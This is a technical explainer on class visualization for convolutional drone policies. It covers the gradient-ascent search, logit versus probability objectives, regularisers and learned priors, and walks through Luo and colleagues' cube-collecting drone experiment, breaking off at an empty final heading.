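# Class visualization of a drone's convolutional policy: computing the image that makes each action most likely

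## What a drone policy computes and what class visualization asks of it

Class visualization is a technique for examining a trained neural network. It holds the network fixed and searches for an input, usually an image, that makes one chosen output as large as possible. Researchers developed it on image classifiers, whose outputs are classes such as "saxophone", and later applied it to networks that choose actions. On a drone with a camera, the network's outputs are flight commands, so the search produces an image that makes a command such as "left" as likely as possible. The image is meant to show what in the camera's view makes the drone fly left.

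A drone's policy is the function that turns an observation into a probability for each available action. In the two drone studies that used class visualization, the policy is a convolutional neural network, a type of network common in image recognition.

### From a camera frame to an action

Suppose the camera delivers a small greyscale frame, which is a grid of brightness values. The network's first layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, often three by three, set by training. The computer slides each filter across the frame. At each position, a three-by-three filter's nine weights are multiplied by the nine brightness values beneath them, and the products are added up. A filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right gives 0 on a uniformly bright patch of wall. It gives 3 on a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right,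 and −3 on the mirror image of that patch, so it detects one kind of vertical edge.

The results pass through a function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is a feature map, a grid with large values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Each filter produces its own map, and the next layer's filters run over all these maps, so they respond to combinations of edges. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a Google research post, describes how the layers in classifiers of ten to thirty layers usually progress from detecting edges and corners to components such as a door or a leaf, and finally to whole buildings or trees. A small drone policy has fewer layers and may only need to detect something as simple as a dark patch at the lower left. Feature maps also preserve the layout of the frame, which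 matters in steering because the right action depends on where an obstacle is.

The last layer combines the feature maps into one number per action, the logit. A logit is a raw score: it can be negative, and it has no fixed scale. The softmax formula converts the logits, written z, into probabilities that sum to one:

probability of action i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

An action's probability depends on the other actions' logits as well as its own. In an example from *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025), logits of 3.0, −1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of 0.932, 0.017 and 0.051. If these were the values for left, forward and right, raising the logit for forward to 3.0 and leaving the other two unchanged would lower the probability of left from 0.932 to about 0.49.

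Different drones use the probabilities differently. In *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*, Luo, Green and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated drone to collect cubes using just these three actions. Their policy is stochastic, meaning the computer draws each action at random according to the probabilities. With Santana's numbers, the drone would go left about 93 times in 100 from the same view. In *Reinforcement Learning and Trustworthy Autonomy*, a book chapter on the same task, Luo, Green and colleagues (2018) point out that the policy also has no memory, so a cube that has left the frame no longer affects the drone's actions. The real quadcopter in Kim and Chen's (2015) *Deep Neural Network for Real-Time Autonomous Indoor Navigation* carries out the command its network predicts and hovers when the network's confidence is low.

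### Training by reward or by example

Luo and colleagues trained their policy by reward, with an algorithm known as REINFORCE. The drone flies one episode while the computer stores every frame, the action it drew and the reward that came back: 1 for a cube, 0 for anything else. For each step the computer then works out how the weights would have to change to make the chosen action more probable on that frame. It scales this change by the rewards that followed, counting distant ones for less, and adds up the changes over the episode:

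θ ← θ + α Σₜ gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

θ is the policy's weights, sₜ is the frame at step t, aₜ is the action taken, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the policy's probability for that action. gₜ is the discounted sum of later rewards, and the learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment. Luo and colleagues also rescale the gₜ of each episode to average zero, so that an action followed by less reward than usual becomes less likely. The algorithm discards the data after a single update, and the drone flies again. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (2022) describes this cycle for policies of this kind in general.

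A policy can learn from a pilot's demonstrations instead of from reward. Kim and Chen had an expert fly their quadcopter through corridors and corners, and stored each frame with the pilot's command. Training then raises the probability the policy assigns to that command for that frame, just as a classifier learns to label a photograph of a dog "dog".

Both procedures score only the action, so neither a reward nor a pilot's command indicates which part of the frame should have prompted it. If every cube on the left also darkens the lower left corner of the frame, a policy that responds to the dark corner earns the same reward as one that responds to the cube's shape. The dark corner would be a shortcut, a simple cue that works on the training distribution (the range of images the network met in training) but is not the property a person would expect the network to use. Neither comparing reward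 totals from the same environment nor directly reading the many thousands of weights can show which cue a policy uses.

### The search for an input

Class visualization puts a question to the finished network: of all possible images, which one makes a given action most probable? Luo and colleagues write it as

s* = arg max over s of π(a | s)

where a is the chosen action, say "left", and s is the image. During training the frames are given and the weights change. In class visualization the weights stay as training left them and the pixels change, starting in the drone work from random noise. The result, s*, is a synthetic input that no camera or simulator ever recorded.

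Two other diagnostics, attribution maps and t-SNE maps, start from real observations. An attribution map is a heat map laid over a recorded frame, brightest where the frame most influenced the output. Grad-CAM, the method Luo and colleagues used, computes it from the feature maps of a convolutional layer. A t-SNE map arranges hundreds of recorded frames on a plane, with similar frames close together. Coloring each frame by its action then shows whether similar views lead to similar choices. According to Luo and colleagues, class visualization shows what *would* cause a decision, while the other two techniques show why the network made one. The word "would" matters because the drone may never encounter such a cause.

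### From hidden units to flight commands

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the idea of computing the input that most activates part of a network in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They called it activation maximization, which a later survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), defines for any neuron in any layer. Their networks had learned without labels, from 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural scenes, so there were no classes to maximise. Instead, they chose hidden units, the individual elements inside the network, and searched for the input of a fixed overall strength that activated each unit most.

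Erhan and colleagues were surprised that most searches for a given unit ended in roughly the same pattern from nine random starting images, and that a pattern computed for one unit mostly failed to excite the others. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, however, the searches no longer all led to the same pattern, and they suspected that the method had worked so well because their images were so simple. They also compared their patterns with images sampled from one of the networks, a type that can generate examples as well as process them. The samples were much more likely to pass for real digits or patches. Activation maximization produced features, and people had to decide which examples would fit them.

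Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, moved the search to the output layer of a convolutional classifier they had trained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Each output unit now stood for a known class, so nobody had to find out which unit to maximise. With a penalty on large pixel values, the search produced recognisable but dreamlike pictures, often with several aspects of an object's appearance in one image.

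Class visualization extends easily to a drone because a flight command is just another output unit. Kim and Chen applied it in 2015 to the six commands of a quadcopter trained to copy a pilot, and Luo and colleagues applied it in 2018 to the three actions of a cube-collecting drone. Luo and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to apply class visualization, t-SNE and attribution to cyber-physical systems (machines in which software controls physical hardware), though Kim and Chen had already used class visualization on their quadcopter.

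### The man behind the saxophone

Luo and colleagues explain the appeal of the method with an example from GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier. The image that maximises its saxophone output contains both a saxophone-shaped object and the outline of a man. They attribute this to the training photographs, since the network processes every pixel, including those showing the player, and so picks up whatever biases the collection has. Mordvintsev and colleagues had already published a similar result, in which synthetic dumbbells appeared with a weightlifter's arm attached. They guessed that the network may never have been trained on a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and proposed using visualization to catch and correct such accidents of training.

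Measuring accuracy on more photographs of the same kind would probably not have exposed the saxophonist, because those photographs also contain saxophonists. Similarly, a drone that steers by some peculiarity of the building it trained in will fly well as long as it is tested there. Computing a synthetic image requires no test set, and the image might reveal the peculiarity before anyone flies the drone somewhere else.

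Still, the two examples are persuasive partly because the viewer already knows about saxophones and dumbbells. The man's outline shows that an image containing a player-like shape can get a very high saxophone score, but not how much the network relies on players when it classifies ordinary photographs. Neither publication includes the obvious follow-up test, which is to give the network a photograph of a saxophone on a stand and see whether the saxophone score drops.

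### Three claims a synthetic image might support

If the synthetic image for "left" showed a dark block on the left side of the view, a reader could take it as evidence for any of three claims.

The most modest claim about a generated image is that the policy assigns a high probability to an action, such as "left", when given that image. Anyone can check this by running the image through the network once. Simonyan and colleagues described their result similarly, calling the generated image representative of a class "in terms of the ConvNet class scoring model". The image may not have the highest possible score, because the search climbs from a starting image in small steps and may stop at a local peak. The 20-by-20 patches of Erhan and colleagues had many such peaks.

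A bolder claim is that the network uses this cue on real frames, so that dark blocks on the left raise the probability of "left" when the drone is flying. This claim concerns inputs other than the one the search produced. A frame of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ different forms. Camera views of corridors or cubes are a tiny fraction of these, and the formula for s* does not confine the search to them. The image may also contain several patterns, only some of which contribute to the score. Testing the claim requires real frames, for instance by painting out the block and measuring how far the probability falls. Kim and Chen inferred the cue from the score without such a test when they wrote that their images suggest the classifier "has learned correct features for each flight command".

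For safety, the most important claim is that the policy will behave this way in flight. Luo and colleagues take the images of their best policy to mean that it will most likely choose "left" if a box blocks the left of the camera's view. But in flight the policy samples its actions at random from their probabilities, so it sometimes takes an improbable one, and every action changes the next frame. A policy could respond to the right cue in each frame and still move back and forth forever between two positions, going left from one and right from the other. Detecting this requires a rollout, which means running the policy in its environment and watching where the drone goes.

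## How the image for an action is computed

Luo and colleagues define the image for an action a as s* = arg max over s of π(a | s), the image that makes the policy most likely to choose a. This definition gives no formula for computing the image, and there are far too many possible frames to try them all. The search therefore starts from an arbitrary image and improves it in small steps by gradient ascent.

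### The loop

For the action "left", the loop runs as follows.

1. The computer fills the frame with random noise or a uniform grey.
2. It runs the frame through the network and records the logits and probabilities.
3. It computes the gradient, which has one number per pixel: the rate at which the probability of "left" rises as that pixel gets brighter.
4. It adds a small multiple of the gradient to the frame, so that pixels with positive numbers brighten and pixels with negative numbers darken.
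5. It clamps the frame, meaning that any pixel outside the valid range, say 0 to 1, goes back to the nearest valid value.
6. It returns to step 2, and stops when the probability no longer rises or after a fixed number of rounds.

Many recipes also blur the frame a little in each round, or shift it by a few pixels before step 2. With a blur r and a step size ε, one round becomes

s ← clamp( r(s) + ε · ∂π(a | s)/∂s )

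The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* gives the same update without the clamp.

Backpropagation computes the gradient for every pixel in a single backward pass by multiplying the rates of change of each layer, from the output down to the pixels. Estimating the gradient by brute force would mean brightening each pixel slightly in turn and rerunning the network to measure the change in probability. The edge filter described earlier has −1 in its left column and 1 in its right, so for each unit of brightness added to a pixel, its output rises by 1 if the pixel is under the right column and falls by 1 if it is under the left. If a stronger output at that spot makes "left" more probable, following the gradient brightens the pixels on the right and darkens those on the left, and the filter's pattern gradually appears in the image. Where the ReLU has set the filter's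 output to zero, small changes to the pixels beneath it have no effect through that filter. A pixel that affects the network's output only through such inactive filters keeps its starting value.

The steps have to be small because the gradient is accurate only near the current image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that the problem is in general non-convex, so even small steps may end at a local maximum. The user also has to choose the step size and the number of rounds.

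### Logits or probabilities

Simonyan and colleagues maximised a different quantity:

arg max over I of S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

Here I is the image, S_c(I) is the logit of class c, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ is the weight of this penalty. They started from an image of zeros. They had trained the network on photographs with the average photograph subtracted, so an image of zeros represented the average photograph, and they added the average back to the finished image.

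They chose the logit because the search can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of the other classes instead of raising that class's own score. When they tried maximising probabilities, the results were "not visually prominent". Luo and colleagues say they used this class visualization method, but they state their objective as the action's probability.

The gradient shows how the two objectives differ. The logarithm of the softmax formula is

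log π_a = z_a − log Σ_b exp(z_b)

where b runs over all actions. Differentiating with respect to the pixels s turns the first term into ∂z_a/∂s. The second becomes the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the actions' probabilities. The derivative of log π_a equals the derivative of π_a divided by π_a, so multiplying through by π_a gives

∂π_a/∂s = π_a ( ∂z_a/∂s − Σ_b π_b ∂z_b/∂s )

The sum still contains the action a itself. Taking it out leaves

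∂π_a/∂s = π_a (1 − π_a) ( ∂z_a/∂s − Σ_{b≠a} α_b ∂z_b/∂s ), with α_b = π_b / (1 − π_a)

Each weight α_b is a rival action's share of the remaining probability, so the weights add up to one. Wang and Wang derived this weighted contrast for image classifiers in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022). A search on the probability therefore favours pixels that raise the logit for "left" more than they raise the logits of its rivals, with the most probable rival counting most. A dark patch that raises all three logits equally has no effect on the probability.

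The factor π_a(1 − π_a) controls how fast the search moves. It is largest, at 0.25, when π_a is one half, and shrinks towards zero as π_a approaches 0 or 1. The search therefore barely moves if it starts from an image for which the policy almost never goes left, and it slows to a halt as the policy becomes almost certain to go left. Maximising log π_a, which peaks at the same image, removes the factor π_a, so the search slows only when π_a is close to 1.

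### A camera with three pixels

An invented policy with a three-pixel camera illustrates the difference. The values d_L, d_C and d_R, each between 0 and 1, measure how dark the left, centre and right of the view are. The logits for left, forward and right are 2d_L, 2d_C and 2d_R, so the drone tends to fly towards whatever is dark. The search starts with all three values at 0.5, which gives each action a probability of one third.

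The gradient of the left logit is (2, 0, 0). Following it darkens the left pixel until its value is clamped at 1, while the other two pixels don't change. The resulting image is (1, 0.5, 0.5), and the policy gives "left" a probability of about 0.58 on it.

The gradient of the probability at the same starting point is about (0.44, −0.22, −0.22), so the search darkens the left pixel and brightens the other two. With a step size of 0.5, the probability rises from 0.33 to 0.49, 0.67, 0.73 and 0.77 over the first four rounds. The fifth round produces the image (1, 0, 0), with a probability of about 0.79. This image shows what distinguishes "left" from the other actions, and two of its three pixels represent things that must be absent.

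An image can make an action more likely by lowering the scores of the other actions. Simonyan and colleagues considered this a defect, and with 1,000 classes it may well be one, since the other 999 can all affect the image. With a drone that has only three commands, the influence of the other two may be useful, because a developer who wants to know why it goes left usually wants to know why it goes left *rather than forward*.

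Logits also have a weakness that Wang and Wang demonstrate on linear classifiers, which is that adding the same amount to every class's score changes the logits but not the predictions. Suppose we add 5d_R to all three logits of the toy policy. The action probabilities stay the same on every frame, so the policy behaves exactly as before. But the left logit is now 2d_L + 5d_R, so following its gradient darkens the right pixel as well. The search ends at (1, 0.5, 1), where the probability of "left" is only 0.42. Someone looking at this image would conclude that an obstacle on the right helps to send the drone left, although it does the opposite. Maximizing the probability instead still gives (1, 0, 0).

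Experiments on classifiers confirm that following the two gradients produces different results. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated one of Wang and Wang's tests on nine image classifiers. They started from real photographs and changed each pixel by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Following the gradient of the logit raised the logit, while following the weighted contrast, which points in the same direction as the gradient of the probability, raised the probability and the classifier's accuracy.

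When the search starts from scratch, the gap can be large. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) made three images for each ImageNet class with several methods, then classified the images with the same network used to make them. Two of the methods, MACO and one they call Fourier, maximise logits by searching over an image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels. MACO also fixes the strength of each frequency at a typical photograph's value. ResNet50, a common classifier, assigned only 21% of the Fourier images and 29% of the MACO images to the intended class. MACO's image for "Maltese dog" was classified as a silky terrier with a probability of 0.41 and as a coral reef with a probability of 0.20.

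Görgün and colleagues blame irrelevant features in such images. Their settings may also contribute, because they optimised each image using small random crops but tested it whole. Another cause, according to the survey, is that an image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the logit for "impala" too, because the two antelopes look alike. For a drone, the equivalent would be an image computed for "left" that makes "forward" more likely than "left".

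In practice, however, logits give better-looking pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found this too in *Feature Visualization*, a standard reference for these techniques, but doubted the usual explanation. They suggested that the softmax may be harder to optimise. The fading gradient fits their suggestion, since a class among 1,000 typically starts with a probability near 0.001, where the factor π_a(1 − π_a) is also about 0.001. But they also tried a reformulation meant to make the softmax easier to optimise, and it seemed no better than the raw probabilities, so fading is probably not the full explanation. Fading should be weaker for a policy with three actions. If the actions start out about equally likely, each probability is about one third and the factor is about 0.22, close to its maximum.

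### An image for an action the policy never chooses

Suppose instead that training has produced a faulty version of the toy policy, with logits of −3 for left, 2d_L + 2d_C for forward and 2d_R for right. The left logit no longer depends on the view, and a dark patch on the left now sends the drone forward.

The only way to make "left" more probable is to lower the other two logits, which are lowest when nothing in the view is dark. The best image for "left" is therefore the empty frame, (0, 0, 0), where the probability of "left" is e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + 2), or about 0.024. The search finds this image and raises the probability about fivefold from 0.005 at the starting point. But the policy still chooses forward or right on an empty frame about 40 times in 41. Someone who saw only the image might conclude that open space makes the drone turn left.

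The image optimized for an action does not necessarily make the policy choose that action. Luo and colleagues obtained a similar image from a drone policy that ignored cubes on its left, and in their book chapter they interpret it as showing that an empty field of view would cause a left turn. Computing the probabilities of all the actions on the finished image would settle whether such an interpretation is right. This requires only one forward pass, and a synthetic image published without these probabilities is hard to interpret.

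In this case, the failure of a search on the logit is easier to notice. The left logit is constant, so its gradient is zero and the search returns the starting image unchanged.

### What regularisers put into the picture

With real networks, the bare loop usually produces an image that looks like static. The survey shows one that a classifier confidently labels "bell pepper" but that looks to a person like fine-grained noise. Olah and colleagues trace part of this noise to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values, which imprint a checkerboard pattern on the gradient. Researchers suppress the noise with regularisers, and most of the progress in the field's first decade came from better ones. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) compares five regularisers and credits each to a different group: a penalty on large pixel values, blurring, total variation, jitter, and a comparison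 with patches of real photographs.

A regulariser R is usually subtracted as a penalty, so the search maximises score − λR. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that this amounts to assuming in advance that an image's probability is proportional to exp(−λR). The resulting image then mixes what the network responds to with what the penalty favours. The two mix thoroughly in the original toy policy, whose logits are 2d_L, 2d_C and 2d_R.

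| What the search maximises | Best image (left, centre, right) | Probability of "left" |
|---|---|---|
| Left logit, starting from 0.5 | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.58 |
| Probability of "left" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.79 |
| Left logit minus the sum of squared darkness values | (1, 0, 0) | 0.79 |
| Left logit minus any amount of total variation | (1, 1, 1) | 0.33 |

The penalty on squared values, known as an L2 penalty, pulls every pixel towards zero unless the network pulls it elsewhere. In the toy case, it yields exactly the same image as maximising the probability, so the image alone can't show why the centre and right are empty. When the search maximises the probability, they are empty because dark patches there would favour other actions. With the penalty, they are empty because the left logit does not depend on them, so the penalty brings them to zero. If the penalty measured distance from mid-grey instead,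 they would end at 0.5. Simonyan and colleagues' penalty pulls towards the average photograph.

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and penalising it favours smooth areas. *Saliency-Driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks* (Addepalli, Tamboli and colleagues, 2020) defines the penalty as the sum over all pixels of |I(i+1, j) − I(i, j)| + |I(i, j+1) − I(i, j)|. In the toy example, the smoothest way to have a dark left pixel is to darken everything, which returns the probability to its starting value of one third. The effect is milder in real networks because their inputs have many more pixels and their scores depend on more specific patterns. When Addepalli and colleagues added the penalty to a search for the tench, a fish, the skin became smoother and the eye stood out more, because the edges of the eye raised the score by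 more than they added to the penalty.

Blurring in every round is less selective. Olah and colleagues note that it is equivalent to a penalty that grows with spatial frequency, and that it discourages real edges along with the noise. This matters for a drone because a soft dark blob on the left could come either from a network that responds to dark areas or from one that responds to the sharp outline of a cube, which the blurring has smeared. A bilateral filter, which smooths areas but preserves edges, reduces the problem.

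Jitter, rotation and scaling constrain the image without a penalty term. In each round the computer randomly shifts, turns or resizes the image before computing the gradient, so only patterns that keep their effect under these changes can accumulate. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps per image. They shifted it by up to 16 pixels and later by up to 8 more, rescaled it by up to 5 percent and rotated it by up to 5 degrees. This is harmless for a classifier, since a dog moved a few pixels is still a dog, but a steering policy's action depends on position. On a frame of 28 by 28 pixels, a shift of 16 would move an obstacle from one side of the view to the other. Even much smaller shifts favour broad shapes over precisely placed ones, so a broad dark region in a jittered image is weak evidence that the policy ignores exact position.

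None of these methods prevents the search from repeating an object. The search can raise a logit by making one object more convincing or by adding more objects, and Addepalli and colleagues observed both. Their image for "Madagascar cat" contained two cats after 100 rounds, three after 200 and four after 500. Similarly, two dark blocks in a drone's synthetic image would not show that the policy looks for two obstacles.

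The basic method has changed little since then. *SALVE* (2025) starts from random noise and combines an L2 penalty, total variation and random transformations. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies jitter, rotation, scaling and total variation to the compressed internal image of a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. Both target an internal feature of the network, such as a pattern of activity that another network has isolated, rather than an action or a class.

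### Priors learned from real images

Penalties only capture simple properties of natural images, such as smoothness. A learned prior is a second network that has been exposed to many real images and restricts the search to pictures like them. In the version that the survey describes, a generator G turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and the loop changes the code instead of the pixels. Applied to a drone, the objective would be

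h* = arg max over h of π(a | G(h))

Changing one number in the code alters many pixels together, so whole objects appear instead of the scattered fragments that the pixel search produced. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a written prompt instead of the code. Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, turns the prompt into a picture, the classifier scores the picture, and *DEXTER* uses the score to revise the prompt.

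Images made with a generator look far better, but it is harder to tell whether a feature comes from the policy or the generator. If a synthetic image for "left" showed a cube with a crisp shadow, the shadow might matter to the policy, or the generator might add one to every cube. Olah et al. and Görgün et al. both raise this objection. An off-the-shelf generator is also a poor match for a drone because it was trained on photographs rather than frames from the drone's camera. Researchers have trained generators on an agent's own frames to avoid this.

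Zhou and colleagues add a statistical argument against searching for a single best image at all, even under a good prior. In high dimensions the most probable image can be quite unlike a typical one. Consider frames of 784 pixels, each drawn independently from a bell curve around mid-grey. The single most probable frame is uniformly grey, yet every frame anyone ever draws will be full of noise. A maximum can be just as unrepresentative of the images that activate a network in practice. They therefore sample many images from a distribution proportional to

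p(x) exp(β s(x))

where p(x) is the probability of the image x according to a diffusion model, s(x) is the activation of the feature under study, and β sets how strongly the activation counts. They tested this on 100 internal features of DINOv3, a large vision network. On a scale from 1 to 4, four human raters gave the resulting sets of images an average of 2.92 for how clearly they conveyed a shared concept, against 1.92 for MACO.

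The raters judged the images' clarity, not their correctness, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that looks unnatural but matters to the network. This is a serious limitation for safety. If a rendering glitch or a strip of lens glare makes a drone go left, a prior that assigns such features low probability will tend to keep them out of the computed image.

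VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, replaces maximisation with distribution matching. It records the distribution of activations that 50 real photographs of a class cause in the network's layers, then adjusts a synthetic image until its activations have a similar distribution. This discourages repetition, because an image of four cats would produce more strong activations than a normal photograph. ResNet50 assigned 99.9% of the resulting images to the right class, and the 58 people in a user study found them easier to interpret than those of competing methods.

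The image now shows what pictures of a class have in common inside the network, whether or not the network relies on it. On a drone, the reference set would presumably be frames on which the policy chose "left". If those frames usually also contained a certain wall, the wall would appear in the image even if the policy ignored it. Görgün and colleagues describe this problem for internal units and counter it by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the output. When they applied the weights to the class "agaric", a mushroom, the image showed only the cap and the colour of the mushroom's spore print. It was less recognisable as a mushroom, but probably closer to what the classifier uses.

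### Starting points and settings

In the toy example, a search on the left logit does not change the centre and right pixels, so starting from 0.2 instead of 0.5 would have given (1, 0.2, 0.2). Real networks behave similarly. Görgün and colleagues observe that irrelevant areas of an image hardly change during the search and remain noise, and they make these areas transparent in the finished picture.

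The starting point can also determine which of several maxima the search reaches. Suppose a policy's left logit is the larger of 2d_L and 2d_C, so that a dark patch in either place is enough to make it high. A search on this logit darkens the left pixel if it starts from (0.6, 0.5, 0.5) and the centre pixel if it starts from (0.5, 0.6, 0.5). Both images are correct maxima, but each shows only one of the two patches that can make the logit high.

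Repeating the search from fresh noise may not reveal everything that triggers an action. Erhan and colleagues saw searches from different random starts converge, but according to the survey, this is also common for units that respond to several quite different things. Agreement among ten runs therefore does not prove that only one kind of view triggers the action. Starting from the averages of different groups of training images finds more variety. Olah and colleagues computed several images at once and rewarded differences between them. One unit had seemed to respond to the top of a dog's head, with eyes, but the varied images showed that it responded mostly to the texture of fur. A real photograph of a spoon with a similar texture also activated it. Rewarding variety can, however, introduce unrelated details, including eyes.

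The choice of coordinates can also affect the resulting image. Olah and colleagues searched over spatial frequencies, scaled to equal strength, because this produced clearer images faster. Changing the coordinates leaves the local maxima where they are but changes the path of the search, so the search may reach a different maximum. They could not tell whether the new coordinates only sped up the search or also acted as a regulariser.

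Luo and colleagues say the method's main drawback is the number of settings that need manual tuning. This is a problem because people tend to tune until the picture makes sense to them. A developer who adjusts the blur and the step size until the image for "left" shows an obstacle on the left has partly built that expectation into the result. The network also may not respond strongly to an image that looks sensible. When Görgün and colleagues raised the resolution of MACO's images from 224 to 1,024 pixels a side, they found the pictures easier to read, but the share that ResNet50 assigned to the intended class fell from 29% to 2%.

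## Three drone policies with known behaviour: the cube-collecting experiment

Synthetic images are easier to judge when the developer already knows how the policy behaves. Luo and colleagues computed them for three policies they had watched in a simulator. The "good" policy collected most of the cubes, and the "poor" policy collected them only by chance. The "right-and-forward" policy collected every cube on its right and none on its left. If class visualization works on a drone, the three sets of images should differ in ways that match these behaviours.

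### The cube task

The experiment ran in AirSim, a drone and car simulator that Microsoft built in 2017 on the Unreal game engine. Luo and colleagues removed unnecessary detail from one of its sample worlds and placed three cubes ahead of the drone, at regular intervals along the flight path, each at a random height and distance to the side. The drone could only move left, right or forward. For each action, the program calculated a displacement and put the drone at its new position, so the policy had to learn where to go but not how to keep the drone in the air.

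The policy's input was a greyscale picture from the front camera. Luo and colleagues widened the camera's field of view from 90 to 135 degrees to keep the cubes in sight. They also made each cube vanish as soon as the drone hit or flew past it. Otherwise a drone moving sideways could have hit a cube that had left the frame, and a policy without memory would have received a reward unrelated to anything in the picture. An episode ended when the drone had collected all the cubes, crossed an invisible boundary or used up its steps.

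With at most three rewards per episode, it is hard to tell good moves from bad ones. Crediting each action with the episode's total would make every action in a successful episode more likely, including wrong turns. Discounting concentrates the credit on the moves shortly before a cube. With a discount rate of 0.9, for example, the move that hits the cube gets a credit of 1, and a move ten steps earlier gets 0.35. Over many episodes, this links each turn to what the camera showed shortly before the drone reached a cube.

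### From noise to nine images

For each policy, Luo and colleagues computed one image per action. They suggest correcting the image by the mean and standard deviation of the frames the drone recorded and using step sizes as large as 20, in addition to blurring the image between rounds.

A step size of 20 is less extreme than it sounds, because the gradients it multiplies can be small. Suppose that brightening one pixel from 0 to 1 would raise the logit for "left" by 0.1 and leave the other logits unchanged. When the probability of "left" is one half, its gradient at that pixel is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, so a step size of 20 brightens the pixel by 0.5 in a single round, which is still half its range. Large steps keep the search moving where the gradient is weak, but they can carry it past a nearby maximum.

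Because the correction subtracts the average of the recorded frames, a dark area in the finished picture may only be darker than usual for that part of the view. The correction could also leave traces of the average frame in the picture. The drone's three actions never changed its height, so the horizon was presumably in about the same place in every frame and would appear in the average.

Luo and colleagues write that generating such images is "currently an art", and their book chapter does not give the settings used for each of the nine. A fair comparison between policies needs the same settings for every image, since stronger blurring alone could make a clear dark patch hard to make out.

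### What the nine images looked like

| Policy | Image for "left" | Image for "forward" | Image for "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Dark area on the left, faint horizon | Dark area ahead, faint horizon | Dark area on the right |
| Poor | Murky noise | Murky noise | Murky noise |
| Right-and-forward | Nearly empty view | Dark area on the left | Dark area on the right |

Luo and colleagues conclude from the top row that the good policy moves towards whatever blocks the camera's view. The dark area changes sides with the action, as the task requires. An arbitrary network would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so the images are decent evidence that the policy responds to the position of dark areas. The chapter does not report the probabilities that the policy assigned to the finished images, so it is unclear how strongly the policy responds.

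The faint horizon is harder to interpret, because it might reflect something the policy uses or might come from the average frame. But a trace of the average frame should appear in all three images, and Luo and colleagues mention the horizon only for "left" and "forward".

Luo and colleagues also noticed that the good policy's images for "left" and "right" are not quite mirror images. The policy may treat the two sides differently, or the random starting images may have caused the difference. Repeating the searches from different noise can separate these explanations, but they do not report doing so. Kirtas, Tsampazis and colleagues (2024) ran repeated searches in *Using Part-based Representations for Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with a policy that balanced a pole on a cart. Its input was four numbers: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and the speed of its tip.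 They computed the best input for each of the two actions from three starting points. In most cases the pole's angle changed a great deal, while the other three numbers stayed near their starting values. Someone who saw only one search might have mistaken those leftover values for something the policy prefers.

The images for the right-and-forward policy match its known behaviour. Its image for "right" resembles the good policy's, and its image for "forward" has a dark area on the left, which fits a drone that flies straight past cubes on that side. The dark area is the most informative result of the experiment because it suggests what the policy does when it should turn left. Counting the cubes it collected would not show whether it flies forward or turns right when a cube is on its left.

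The image for "left" is less clear, and the chapter describes it in two ways. According to the caption, only an empty field of view would make this drone go left. In the text, Luo and colleagues describe a small response to objects on the left, dominated by the forward response. For an image that maximises the *probability* of "left", these descriptions imply different policies. If a dark patch on the left raises the logit for "forward" more than the logit for "left", and "forward" is the main rival, the search removes the patch and leaves that side empty. If a faint patch survives, darkness on the left must still make "left" slightly more likely overall. Measuring the probability with and without the patch would show which case applies. An empty image can be the best one available and still leave the action very unlikely, as in the earlier example of a policy that never turns left.

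According to the caption, an empty view should never occur in the simulation. This is true for a drone that collects its cubes, but a drone that misses the last cube could face an empty scene for a while, depending on how far away the front boundary is. This is because cubes also vanish when the drone flies past them, and the episode continues until the drone crosses a boundary or runs out of steps. The right-and-forward policy regularly misses cubes, so its recorded frames might include empty views. Its action probabilities on those frames would directly test the caption.

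### The value of knowing the answer

The three policies did the same task in the same simulator, so if the settings were also the same, differences between their images should come from what each policy had learned. A dark area on the left of an image for "forward" is more informative when compared with the good policy's image for the same action, where the dark area is straight ahead, and with the record of which cubes each drone collected.

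However, Luo and colleagues already knew which policy had produced which images when they interpreted them. In a blind test, people who had not seen the drones fly would try to match each of the three sets of images to a behaviour. Someone guessing would get all three right one time in six, so a convincing test would need many participants and preferably more policies, including some that ignore the right side instead of the left.

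Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) tested attribution maps this way in *Grad-CAM*, the paper that introduced the method of that name. They showed untrained people maps from two image classifiers of different accuracy, and the people could tell which classifier was stronger even when both made the same predictions. The study used a sharper variant of Grad-CAM on ordinary photographs, so the result does not carry over to synthetic images of a drone's view.

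### A dark area or a cube?

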